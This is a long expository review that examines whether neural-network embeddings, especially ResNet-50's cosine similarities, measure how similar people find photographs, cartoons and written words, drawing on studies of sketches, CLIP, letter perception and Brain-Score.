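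Averaging can greatly increase the share of variance that a network explains. Suppose a network's scores correlate at only .21 with the ratings of 7,140 pairs, and a researcher sorts the pairs by score and averages them in 100 groups of about 71. The unexplained variance falls from .956 for single pairs to about .013 for the averages, while the explained variance stays near .044. The network then explains .044 / (.044 + .013), or about 77%, of the variance in the averages. So the study supports a systematic relation between embedding distance and perceived similarity, with roughly the shape that Shepard predicted, but it doesn't show that a network can reliably predict how similar people will find two particular photographs.

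Two of its other results agree with the odd-one-out studies. The curved relation appeared reliably only in the last four hidden layers of a version of VGG, and models trained with language were consistently among the closest to people.

### Similarity depends on the task

All of these measures give a pair of photographs one fixed score, but people's judgements change with what else they have in mind. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the two vehicles, leaving the dog as the odd one out. When people had a photograph of a deer as the reference, they grouped the two pictures containing animals and chose the canoe as the odd one out.

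Born and colleagues built a model in which the reference photograph determines how much each part of the embedding counts. It predicted people's choices up to 15% more accurately than a model with fixed weights, and it improved predictions even for networks already trained to match human judgements. A fixed cosine can't reflect such influences, including any effect of the pain task on the later ratings.

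People may also differ in what they base their similarity judgements on. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) started from DreamSim, an embedding that already matches the judgements of people in general, and learned a separate set of weights for each participant from judgements of 100 images. With enough ratings per person, the same approach could distinguish people who judge mainly by appearance from those who judge mainly by category, which the pain study's group medians can't do.

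The best network and layer also depend on the kind of similarity. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), DINOv2, a network trained without labels, was the best at predicting judgements of colour similarity but only average at choosing the odd one out by meaning. CLIP was the best at the odd-one-out task but unremarkable on colour. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues note that the middle layers of small networks match human judgements best when people compare a picture with distorted copies of itself, whereas the final layers are best for comparing different objects.

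The pain study has far too little data to test how much re-weighting ResNet-50's embedding would raise the correlation. It has only 108 pairs, made from 24 pictures, to fit 2,048 weights. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) tried to learn weights from brain responses to 55 street scenes, or 1,485 pairs, and the weights did not generalise.

Researchers could instead use weights fitted to a large collection such as THINGS. But people's choices in THINGS partly reflect meaning, so predicting the pain study's ratings well with those weights would not show that its participants had judged by appearance.

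## What happens when the same object is drawn or turned into a cartoon?

Every pair in the pain study's rating task included a cartoon, so the results for photographs apply to it only indirectly. A network that has learned to label photographs often fails on drawings of the same objects, and its last layers represent drawn and photographed objects differently. People easily recognise objects in drawings. Mukherjee and Rogers (2024), in *Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks*, cite evidence that five-month-old infants notice the likeness between a photograph and a line drawing of the same face. Chimpanzees can transfer a learned response from some photographs of a kind of object to others, but not to line drawings.

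### Forty-two objects in three formats

Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, tested VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on the same ImageNet photographs as ResNet-50. They used photographs of 42 objects, half natural and half manmade, with the backgrounds removed. A professional artist drew each object twice. The "drawings" had nearly the same contours as the photographs but very different colour and texture. The "sketches" had less detail, and also distorted the contours and the sizes of some parts.

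The researchers accepted any label within the right category, so any breed of dog counted as "dog". For comparison, 480 people gave one-word labels to the pictures, and each person saw only one format. The last two rows of the table show retrained versions of the network.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, standard training | 79% | 14% | 2% |
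| VGG-16, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, late layers retrained on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

With 42 objects, 14% is six correct answers and 2% is one. But the embedding could still be useful when the label is wrong, because the error may come from the classifier. Singer and colleagues therefore also looked at the layers before the classifier.

### Where drawings and photographs diverge

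For each layer, they made one dissimilarity matrix for the photographs, one for the drawings and one for the sketches. They then compared the matrices using Spearman's rho. A high correlation means that the network arranges the objects in much the same way in both formats. For example, if the photographed dog is closer to the photographed cat than to the photographed hammer, the same is true of the drawn versions. The correlation can be high even if the photographed dog is far from the drawn dog.

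The correlation between photographs and drawings was low for raw pixels, rose from the first pooling layer to the fourth of five, then dropped sharply by the last layer before the classifier. The correlation between photographs and sketches rose and fell in the same way, but at a lower level, and ended near zero. Drawings and sketches also became more alike up to the fourth pooling layer, but stayed that way in the late layers.

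The researchers ran the same pictures through a VGG-16 with random weights to test whether training caused the late drop. The correlations also rose in the early and middle layers of this network, so part of the rise comes from the architecture. Convolution can preserve local shape and discard texture even when its filters are random. But the correlations did not drop in the untrained network's late layers. Training the network to label photographs therefore made its representations of the formats more similar in some early layers and less similar from the fifth pooling layer onwards.

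Singer and colleagues suspected texture bias, since drawings lack the textures, such as fur and metal, that help the network classify photographs. Results from the version trained on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture is a poor guide to the class, support this. That version recognised half of the drawings, and the late drop was smaller. It still did worse on drawings than people did, so texture bias is probably only part of the explanation.

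### Why the late drop matters for cosine similarity

The researchers also mapped all 126 pictures together. Drawings and sketches began to form a single cluster, separate from the photographs, at the third pooling layer, and the clustering grew stronger up to the last layer before the classifier. A format effect like this can hide the effect of category in a pooled correlation.

The late layers still contained information about the drawn objects. A linear classifier trained on the late-layer activations for some of the drawings could sort other drawings into natural and manmade objects, and one trained on sketches could do the same for other sketches. But a classifier trained on photographs did no better than chance on drawings or sketches. The only classifier that worked on another type of image was the one trained on drawings, which also worked on sketches.

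One possible reason is that the network shifts every drawing by the same amount in the same direction. The drawings could then all land on one side of the boundary learned from photographs, even if the objects kept the same arrangement. Subtracting each format's mean would correct this. In VGG-16, however, the arrangement also changed, so a constant shift is unlikely to be the whole problem.

The other possibility is that the network represents the same distinction in different dimensions for each format. Suppose the four numbers in an embedding measure fur, metal, rounded outlines and straight outlines:

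| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with the drawn dog |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn dog | (0, 0, 4, 1) | 1 |
| Drawn car | (0, 0, 1, 4) | .47 |
| Photographed dog | (4, 0, 1, 1) | .29 |
| Photographed car | (0, 4, 1, 1) | .29 |

The dog and the car are easy to tell apart in either format, but the drawn dog is equally similar to both photographs. Subtracting each format's mean doesn't help here, because the drawn dog's cosine similarity to each photograph then becomes 0.

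If the pain study used ResNet-50's last layer, its cosines between cartoons and photographs may also contain little information about category, even if those between cartoons and drawings contain a lot. In the earlier calculation of how format can hide category, a network that separated the categories perfectly for drawings, but not at all for photographs or words, would reach a pooled rho of only about .08.

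Using an earlier layer would not necessarily predict human judgements better. Singer and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices from 742 people, always with three pictures in the same format, and compared these choices with the network's similarities. Photographs and drawings were most alike in the fourth pooling layer, but the match with people kept improving up to the fifth for all three formats. At every layer, the network matched people better on photographs than on drawings.

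ResNet-50 may have a milder form of the problem because, unlike VGG-16, it has no large fully connected layers before the classifier. In a similar analysis of vNet, a network made only of convolutional layers, accuracy on drawings and sketches also fell. The formats diverged again, but less strongly than in VGG-16. Earlier research had also found that networks do fairly well on coloured, highly detailed drawings, so a detailed colour cartoon may be easier for ResNet-50 than a black-and-white line drawing is for VGG-16.

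### Retraining only the late layers

If the early and middle layers already represent drawings well, retraining the late ones should be enough. Singer and colleagues froze VGG-16 up to the fourth pooling layer and trained the rest on ImageNet-Sketch. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced this dataset, which is far smaller than ImageNet, with about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

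Accuracy on drawings rose from 14% to 79%, while accuracy on photographs did not change significantly. The features the network had learned from photographs therefore already contained most of the information needed to recognise these drawings. The late layers also arranged photographed and drawn objects more similarly than before.

After retraining, the network's similarities matched human judgements better for drawings and sketches but worse for photographs. It still recognised only 21% of the sketches, which was not a reliable improvement on 2%. The ImageNet-Sketch pictures are mostly detailed, so they may not prepare a network for very simple ones. Singer and colleagues also suggest that recognising such sketches may require processing global shape, which these networks do poorly.

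### Cartoons made of a few simple shapes

In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026), Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues tested older and very recent networks on even simpler pictures. Their third experiment used 24 items from six categories (faces, bodies, animals, plants, objects and places), each shown as a colour photograph, a line drawing and a geometric cartoon. They made the line drawings by running an edge-detection program on new photographs and simplifying the results by hand. The cartoons contained at most ten lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles, so a fish could be an ellipse with a triangle for a tail.

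To score a network, they ranked the 24 cartoons by how close their embeddings were to each photograph's embedding. If the correct cartoon was closest, the network scored 1 for that photograph, and if two others were closer, it scored 3. They averaged these ranks over all the items, and did the same for photographs with line drawings and for line drawings with cartoons. Random guessing would average 12.5.

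The best network, DINOv3 base, averaged 2.2. It had learned from about 1.7 billion images without category labels. The researchers assumed a human score of 1 because people recognise the pictures immediately, but they did not test anyone on the matching task. In a separate test, ten adults named the selected cartoons correctly more than 90% of the time, so a human score close to 1 is plausible.

To find out why some networks scored higher than others, the researchers predicted each network's score from its training method, training set size, architecture and number of parameters, then shuffled one property at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. Shuffling the training method lowered the explained variance by .78, compared with .14 for training set size. The number of parameters had no reliable effect. Networks trained with DINO, which uses no labels, scored highest, followed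 by networks trained on images with captions. Networks trained to classify, as ResNet-50 was, scored lowest.

The effects of training method and dataset size are hard to separate, because the classification networks generally learned from much smaller datasets (a correlation of −.69). Each network's score also comes from its best-performing layer, which was the last layer in only 49% of the networks, so always using the last layer would underestimate about half of them.

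Cosine distance and ordinary distance gave equivalent results here. The scoring method probably mattered more than the choice of formula. The task compared each photograph only with cartoons, so a general difference between photographs and cartoons could hurt the results much less than in the pain study, which ranked all formats together. The task also tested only whether the network could find the same item in another format. A network could do this perfectly and still disagree with people about whether a cartoon dog is more like a photographed cow or a photographed truck.

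### How people judge the similarity of sketches

Mukherjee and Rogers measured perceived similarity directly, using 128 amateur sketches of birds, dogs, cars and chairs from an online drawing game. Each of the 85 participants completed 200 trials. On each trial, they saw three sketches and chose which of two was more like the third. As in the pain study, nobody told them what to base their choices on.

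The researchers used these choices to place the sketches on a two-dimensional map, with sketches that people judged similar close together. The map predicted 72.7% of choices on trials not used to build it, and people agreed with each other on 73.1% of them. They then used regression to predict each sketch's position from its category, labelled parts such as feet and wheels, simple measures of shape, and the deep layers of five networks. They repeated the experiment with 40 participants and 64 abstract shapes that don't resemble real objects. The table gives the share of variance each predictor explained by itself.

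| Predictor | Object sketches | Abstract shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 91% | not applicable |
| Labelled parts | 80% | not applicable |
| Overall shape (Hu moments) | 16% | 63% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with captions | 84% | 79% |
| ResNet-18 | 73% | 68% |
| VGG-19 | 63% | 76% |
| AlexNet | 56% | 72% |
| The same type of transformer, trained to classify | 43% | 64% |

For object sketches, adding a network to all the other predictors explained at most 1% more of the variance. For abstract shapes, it explained 11% to 29% more, depending on the network and on which dimension of the map the regression predicted. The networks therefore captured something about visual similarity that the simpler measures missed, but for recognisable objects this explained almost nothing beyond what category and parts already did.

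Category mattered less for single judgements than the 91% suggests. The sketches formed four clusters on the map, and most of the variance came from the distances between clusters. A sketch's category predicts its cluster but not its position within the cluster. On a single trial, category helps only when exactly one of the two options shares the target sketch's category, which happened on less than 38% of trials. Labelled parts predicted single choices better than category did.

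People also paid attention to appearance within a category. Coarse, blurred versions of the sketches explained, on average, half of the variance within categories.

Mukherjee and Rogers used neither a pain task nor written words, and category still dominated people's judgements. This makes it less likely that the task or the words were the only reason people grouped the pain study's cues by category. But birds, dogs, cars and chairs also have very different shapes and parts, so the experiment can't show that people ignored appearance when telling the categories apart.

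ResNet-18's 73% is much better than one would expect from ResNet-50's .21 in the pain study, but it comes from a regression fitted to human judgements, and all the pictures were sketches. When the researchers predicted choices directly from cosines, no network matched the agreement between people. CLIP was still the best network for object sketches but became the worst for abstract shapes. Its advantage on these shapes therefore depended on the regression selecting and weighting the relevant information.

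### Photographs and drawings in the human brain

In *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, Singer, Cichy and Hebart (2023) studied how the brain handles objects shown in different formats. Participants viewed 48 objects as photographs, drawings and sketches. The researchers used functional MRI data from 23 people to find where the brain represented the objects, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) data from 22 to find when. MEG records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity.

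The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish two objects using brain responses to photographs, then tested it on responses to drawings of the same objects. They did this for every pair of objects and every combination of formats. The classifier performed above chance on responses from early visual cortex and from later regions that respond to objects. In the MEG data, its accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so the brain needed no slow extra step to relate a drawing to a photograph.

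Accuracy was lower across formats than within one, so the researchers call the brain's representation tolerant of format rather than invariant to it. People's similarity judgements changed even less. Matrices built from their odd-one-out choices for photographs, drawings and sketches correlated at .97 for every pair of formats, although nobody compared a photograph directly with a drawing.

Differences between the tests slightly weaken the contrast with VGG-16. The brain classifier only had to distinguish the same two objects in a new format, while the network classifier had to transfer the broad distinction between natural and manmade objects. But the researchers also compared dissimilarity matrices between formats in each brain region and again found that the formats resembled each other. This comparison is closer to the test that showed VGG-16's late drop.

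The artist based the drawings on the photographs, so the two shared many contours. Part of the early brain response could reflect edges in the same places. The pain study's cartoons and photographs presumably showed different individual animals and vehicles, so such overlap would help less.

This brain study also used a network to measure low-level similarity, but the researchers chose and specified an early layer, the second pooling layer of VGG-16. In that layer, the matrices for photographs and drawings correlated at .79, and those for photographs and sketches at .41.

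### What training helps a network with drawings?

*Transformers and CNNs both Beat Humans on SBIR* (2022) reports that networks can outperform people at finding the photograph that matches a sketch. Its ResNets were first trained on ImageNet, and their features came from the last pooling layer, where ResNet-50's embedding is usually taken. They were then trained further on 75,471 sketches of 12,500 photographed objects, with one network for sketches and another for photographs. The result shows that a ResNet can learn to match the two formats, but not that ImageNet training alone is enough.

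Training with captions isn't enough either if all the pictures are photographs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on natural images only. The model then recognised 34.1% of paintings, 20.3% of clip-art images, 19.5% of sketches and 0.8% of very rough doodles. Training on a wider variety of pictures improved accuracy, even when the tested style wasn't among them. Adding sketches helped most with clip art, and adding clip art helped most with sketches. These models still did worse than one that had seen similar examples of the tested classes.

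CLIP does well with drawings. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were too similar to the test images and found that such matches alone could not explain CLIP's high performance. For example, a test sketch of a dog might cause dog sketches to be removed, but sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the training set, so CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general.

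The same uncertainty applies to the best networks on the geometric cartoons. Pajot and colleagues note that collections of up to two billion images are too large to check by hand for geometric shapes. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* warns that large networks might fail on such shapes if their training data contained no human drawings, whereas children recognise and produce geometric drawings with little or no teaching.

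The strongest evidence for training on drawings comes from Singer and colleagues' experiment, which kept the architecture and early layers the same and trained only the late layers on new pictures. The evidence for captions is weaker. Mukherjee and Rogers compared two transformers of the same type, but one of them, CLIP, was trained on far more images as well as on captions, so they could not tell which made the difference. The pain study's ResNet-50 was trained on neither captions nor a special collection of drawings.

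Reducing the influence of format may also be possible without retraining the network. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate directions in the embedding for an image's content and its artistic style. They trained a linear transformation on pairs of images that showed either the same scene in different styles or different scenes in the same style. In the vision models they tested, content and style were separable even though many of the same artificial neurons carried both.

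An ordinary cosine combines content and style in a single score. A cosine calculated only from the content directions should depend less on whether a dog is photographed or drawn. However, Saha and colleagues define content to include the object's identity as well as its shape and layout, so this score would still mix visual resemblance with identity.

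## What happens when the concept is a written word?

The printed word "dog" looks nothing like a dog, whereas a drawing keeps some of the animal's outline. A third of the pairs that people rated in the pain study contained a word. Nothing in ResNet-50's training connected the shapes of letters with animals or vehicles. The labels couldn't teach it this connection, because the network only has to pick one of 1,000 numbered outputs and never receives the name "tabby cat" as letters.

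Even a perfect measure of visual similarity would fail to predict that people put the word "cow" with the cartoon dog, so a low correlation on these pairs wouldn't make the embedding a bad measure of appearance. For the same reason, the outcome for a third of the pairs was largely predictable before anyone ran the network.

Including the word pairs can lower the overall correlation considerably. The made-up network described earlier separates the categories perfectly in drawings and photographs but ranks the word pairs at random. Its rho with the ratings was about .17 for all 108 pairs, but would be about .38 without the 36 word pairs.

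### What a picture-trained network registers in a word

Sutterlin-Guindon and colleagues don't report the font, size or background of the word images, or give separate results for them. What ResNet-50 computed for these six words therefore has to be inferred from similar networks.

Networks trained on photographs do encode the shapes of letters. Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022), in *General object-based features account for letter perception*, tested an AlexNet trained only on ImageNet photographs, using the 26 lowercase letters in 20 fonts. From the third layer to the seventh, a linear classifier could tell two letters apart across fonts and sizes with 95% to 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

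The network's letter similarities also resembled people's. The researchers asked 222 people to find one odd letter among five copies of another, which takes longer when the two letters look alike. From the third layer onwards, the AlexNet trained on objects matched these search times better than an AlexNet trained only on letters. So an embedding trained on pictures can measure reasonably well how alike two letters look. The pain study, however, only compared words with cartoons.

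Letters have no special status in these networks. In *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025) compared VGG-11, an ImageNet-trained network, with MEG recordings from 15 people who viewed Finnish words, invented words, consonant strings, rows of symbols, and words covered in visual noise. About 150 milliseconds after a stimulus appeared, the participants' brains responded more strongly to letters than to symbols. At around 400 milliseconds, they responded more strongly to real and invented words than to consonant strings.

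The network showed neither pattern. Noise produced the strongest activation in its first layer, and this carried over into all the later layers. The researchers call this network "illiterate". They measured the total activation in each layer, which can be the same for two very different activation patterns. Their result is therefore compatible with Janini and colleagues' finding that activation patterns distinguish letters.

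ResNet-50's embedding of a written word probably reflects mostly that the image contains a short row of dark strokes on an empty background, and to some extent which strokes they are. If the cartoons also had plain backgrounds, their embeddings might even be closer to those of the words than to those of photographs with busy backgrounds.

With only six words, chance similarities in spelling could also affect the results. "Dog", "cow" and "horse" all contain an "o", while "car", "train" and "truck" don't. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, point out that a unit selective for the letter O might also respond to a picture of a ball. If ResNet-50 has channels that respond to round shapes in general, the embedding could place the animal words closer to the cartoons with wheels, the reverse of how people rated them. This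 is speculation, but it is easy to check with a longer list of animal and vehicle words in several fonts.

### Networks trained to recognise written words

Teaching a network to recognise words doesn't teach it what they mean. Agrawal and Dehaene started with CORnet-Z, a small convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and continued its training with the same 1,000 object classes plus 1,000 written words. Each word appeared in 1,300 training images that varied its position, size and font, as well as its case for English and French. The English version then recognised 87.5% of word images in fonts it had not been trained on. Training on words hardly affected how well the network recognised objects.

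The researchers counted a unit as word-selective if it responded to words far more strongly than to faces, houses, bodies and tools. The pooled last layer had about four such units out of 512 before word training and between 40 and 100 afterwards.

Most of these units respond to one or several letters at a particular place in the word, counted from its beginning or end, which lets the network distinguish FORM from FROM wherever the word appears in the image. Some units in early layers respond to a letter with a blank space beside it, which marks the edge of a word. Later units combine the responses of many of these early units and depend less on where the word is. An earlier network by Hannagan and colleagues (2021) had developed units that code letters by position, and Agrawal and Dehaene replicated this.

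A code of this kind places "horse" near "house" and far from "pony". The training may even work against a link between words and pictures, because words and objects are separate classes among the network's 2,000 outputs. If "dog" were one of the words, the network would have to classify the printed word and a photograph of a dog differently. Agrawal and Dehaene limit their claims to visual word recognition and do not cover any later processing of meaning.

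van Vliet and colleagues also trained their network on words, eventually on 10,000 of them. Its output layer then reproduced the brain's stronger response at 400 milliseconds to real and invented words than to consonant strings. The network had learned only the written forms of words, so spelling alone is enough to produce this difference.

The pain researchers chose their network by its Brain-Score, but a good score of this type doesn't show that a network processes words as readers do. When van Vliet and colleagues used a similar method, predicting brain activity from each layer by linear regression, the network trained only on photographs did about as well as the one trained to recognise 10,000 words.

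### CLIP and the written word

CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions, does connect some written words with what they name. Its training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its caption. Many photographs contain text, such as the name on a shop or a packet, and the caption is likely to contain some of the same words, so recognising the letters helps CLIP find the right caption.

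*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports single units in CLIP that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written words. OpenAI, which made CLIP, describes one in its summary, *multimodal neurons*. This unit responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. For comparison, the 2021 paper includes a unit from Inception v1, an older image network, that responds to photographs of people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces.

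The version of CLIP with the Spider-Man unit is a scaled-up ResNet-50, so a network of this general design can learn to connect a word with a picture. Training is therefore the most likely reason the pain study's ResNet-50 lacks this connection. As in the experiment with sketches, the effect of captions is hard to separate from the effect of CLIP's larger training set.

A cosine depends on the whole embedding, so a few striking units are weak evidence about it. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested the whole embedding in a transformer-based version of CLIP. They made an image of each class name in black-and-white text and did not use CLIP's separate text encoder. For each photograph, they checked whether the closest word image showed the correct class name.

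When CLIP's image encoder processed the names as printed words, CLIP chose the correct name for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs, from 1,000 names, and for 15.6% of photographs of places, from 365 names. Guessing would give 0.1% and 0.3%. When the text encoder processed the names instead, accuracy was 56.7% and 37.3%. So CLIP's image embedding links printed words to photographs, but much less reliably than its text encoder does.

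The pain study's comparison would be harder in one way, because it ranks words together with drawings and photographs, whereas all the options in this test were words. But the pain study's category model only requires distinguishing animals from vehicles, which is much easier than finding one name among 1,000.

### Separating spelling from pictured content

Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP can also match images of meaningless text with the correct string. It did so for 61.8% of 20,000 random letter strings, compared with 76.4% of real words. This suggested that CLIP processes spelling at least partly separately from meaning, so the researchers looked for separate directions for spelling and meaning in the embedding.

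Two trained matrices each project CLIP's 512-dimensional embedding onto fewer dimensions. The "learn to spell" projection keeps 64 dimensions and brings images of text close to the matching strings. The "forget to spell" projection keeps 256 and brings a photograph close to a copy of itself with a word written on it. The table shows how often the correct answer came first.

| Task | Original CLIP | Forget to spell | Learn to spell |
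|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 56.7% | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Name it with an unrelated word written on the photograph | 33.0% | 40.6% | 0.1% |
| Match an image of a real word to its text | 76.3% | 1.4% | 91.9% |
| Match an image of a nonsense string to its text | 61.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% |

The researchers conclude that the method cleanly separates the two abilities. The last two rows support this, but the first two support it less clearly. A word written on a photograph lowers the original network's accuracy by about 24 points, and still by about 10 points after the projection that should ignore spelling. That projection also makes the network slightly worse on ordinary photographs. *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025) describes this and related results more cautiously, as a partial separation.

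These projections matter when considering CLIP as a replacement for ResNet-50. Unmodified CLIP might well predict the pain study's ratings better, but some of the improvement could come from recognising the words "dog" and "horse". A higher correlation would then not show that people had judged by appearance. With spelling removed, CLIP would lose most of its ability to identify the words in the images, and the word pairs would again contain almost no usable information.

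### Do word meanings and images have the same similarities?

Researchers could also represent each word with an embedding learned from text instead of an image of the word. They can compare the similarity matrix from these text embeddings with the one from an image network, although they can't take the cosine between a text embedding and an image embedding.

In *Preserved Structure Across Vector Space Representations*, Amatuni, He and Bergelson (2018) did this for 27 nouns that infants often hear, including all of the pain study's six objects except the horse. The word embeddings came from GloVe, a model trained on text, and have 300 numbers each. The image embeddings came from the last layer of Inception V3, which was trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as ResNet-50, and have 2,048 numbers each. Each image was a photograph of a single object on a grey background. For each noun, the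 researchers chose the image embedding with the smallest total cosine distance to the noun's other image embeddings.

Across the 351 pairs of nouns, the distances between words and the distances between images had a correlation of .30, so one set accounts for about 9% of the variance in the other. On average, 16.5% of a noun's closest neighbours appeared in both the word and image spaces, compared with 4.8% for random embeddings. Car had two neighbours, truck and train, and one of them appeared in both spaces. Dog had four (cow, frog, puppy and cat), and none of them appeared in both.

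Things with similar meanings tend to have similar image embeddings, but the relation is weak. As in the pain study, the pairs are not independent, because they come from only 27 nouns. Noise may have lowered the correlation, since Inception V3's first guess was correct for only 26% of these photographs. The training data may have raised it, because the network learned from labelled photographs that show objects in their usual surroundings. A cow and a horse could then have similar embeddings partly because of the fields around them, which Amatuni and colleagues name as a limitation.

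People who match a word with a picture may not rely on appearance either. In an experiment by Günther and colleagues (2022), participants read a noun and chose which of two images suited it better. *How direct is the link between words and images?* reanalysed their choices and found that embeddings learned from text alone largely explained them. Adding visual information to the embeddings helped modestly, and only in some cases. This fits the idea that the pain study's participants rated the word pairs by meaning.

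### Pictures and written names in the human brain

Recordings from single neurons show that some respond to both pictures of a person and that person's name. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported one in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory where surgeons sometimes place electrodes to study a patient's epilepsy. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes how it fired in response to pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not to other famous actors. Researchers later found neurons that also respond to a person's spoken name.

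OpenAI's summary compares CLIP's Spider-Man unit with this neuron, but the resemblance is limited. Attaching a paper label marked "iPad" to an apple can shift CLIP's answer towards "iPad", whereas people can read the label and still recognise the apple.

De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, examined what different things have in common when the same neuron responds to them. In recordings from 49 patients, they found 261 units (single neurons or small groups of neurons) that each responded to at least two pictures. The people or places that a unit responded to were usually associated with each other, as measured by how often they appeared together on the web. Three measures of visual similarity did not explain these associations.

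The hippocampus, where the pain study found its main mediation effect, is part of the medial temporal lobe. But the neurons that De Falco and colleagues recorded did not simply respond to whole categories. One fired for some of a patient's relatives but not others, and the link with association remained when the researchers compared only pictures from the same category. Neurons like these could help connect the word "dog" with a picture of a dog, but they don't explain why people rate a dog, a cow and a horse as alike.

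## Does a good match to brain recordings make a network a good measure of perceived similarity?

The pain researchers relied on Brain-Score to claim that ResNet-50's architecture simulates early and mid-level visual processing. But a network can score well on Brain-Score even if its cosine similarities rank pictures very differently than people do. Brain-Score fits a regression that gives each of the network's features its own weight, whereas cosine similarity uses the features as they are.

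### What Brain-Score measured

Visual information enters the cortex at an area called V1 and passes through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). This chain of areas is called the ventral stream. Neurons in V1 respond to simple features such as edges in a small part of the scene, neurons in V4 respond to more complex features, and many neurons in IT respond to objects or faces.

In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) compared networks with recordings from 88 neurons in V4 and 168 in IT, taken from two macaques as they viewed 2,560 greyscale pictures of objects from eight categories. They also tested whether the networks made the same kinds of recognition errors as people. The networks with the highest overall scores were DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50.

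An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores .665 on the V4 test and .622 on the IT test. SqueezeNet scores .665 and .616, although it has about a twentieth as many weights and makes far more errors on ImageNet. These two tests therefore give little reason to prefer ResNet-50 to a much simpler network.

The V4 recordings support the claim about mid-level processing, but the claim about early processing needs evidence from V1 or V2, because neither V4 nor IT is an early visual area. Brain-Score later added tests for V1 and V2. The 2018 recordings also came from monkeys, so they support a claim about the human brain only indirectly.

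### How the score works

The V4 and IT scores come from the same procedure:

1. The researchers run the pictures through a network and record the values in one layer.
2. They reduce these values to 1,000 components, which are weighted combinations of the original features chosen to capture as much of the variation between pictures as possible.
3. For each neuron, a regression finds 25 combinations of these components that track the neuron's responses to some of the pictures, and uses them to predict its responses.
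4. They predict the neuron's responses to pictures left out of the regression, and correlate the predictions with the recorded responses.

The last step prevents a network from scoring well just because the regression overfitted the responses. It doesn't test whether the network's own similarities are right, because the regression has already reweighted the network's features, using different weights for each neuron.

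In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers. The first is high for drawings, the second for photographs and the third for animals. A neuron responds to animals in any format.

| Picture | Embedding | Neuron's response | Cosine with the dog cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a dog | (6, 1, 2) | 40 | 1 |
| Drawing of a truck | (6, 1, 0) | 20 | .95 |
| Photograph of a cow | (1, 6, 2) | 40 | .39 |
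| Photograph of a truck | (1, 6, 0) | 20 | .31 |

A regression can predict the neuron's response perfectly by starting at 20 and adding 10 times the third number, ignoring the first two. It also works for a new picture, a photographed horse with the embedding (2, 5, 2), for which it predicts 40, the right response for an animal. But by cosine similarity, the dog cartoon is much closer to the drawn truck than to the photographed cow. People in the pain study rated such pairs the other way round.

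As with the film recommendations, rescaling a feature would change the cosines but not the predictions, because the regression could adjust the feature's weight to compensate. This is not quite true of the real procedure, because a feature that varies very little may be lost when the researchers reduce the layer to 1,000 components.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes this relation mathematically. If two systems have almost identical raw similarities, a fitted linear mapping will also predict one well from the other. The reverse doesn't hold, because a good fitted prediction may depend on changing the weights given to the features.

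Other measures allow less freedom in fitting than the linear prediction that Brain-Score uses. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compares several measures, including matching individual units, rotating one whole set of features to fit another, and linear prediction. Representational similarity analysis, the method in the pain study, compares the similarities directly, without any fitting. Evidence from unfitted comparisons is therefore more relevant than a Brain-Score for judging ResNet-50's cosines.

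### Human brain scans before and after fitting

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine networks, including ResNet-50, both ways. They used brain scans from 24 people viewing 62 colour pictures of faces, objects and places on a grey background. For each person, they made a table of how differently the inferior temporal cortex (IT) responded to each pair of pictures, then compared it with matching tables from the networks.

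For the fitted comparison, they reduced each layer to 100 components and used the brain data to learn how much each component should count. They tested the result on people and pictures not used in the fitting. They did the same with untrained copies of the networks that had random weights. The table shows the average share of explainable variance in IT that the networks accounted for. Explainable variance excludes variance that could not be predicted from other people's brain data.

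| Networks | Without fitting the features | After fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | about 20% | 48% |

Fitting more than doubled the score of the trained networks. Without it, they did no better than random networks with fitted features. Even the "unfitted" scores benefited from some fitting, because Storrs and colleagues used brain data to weight each layer.

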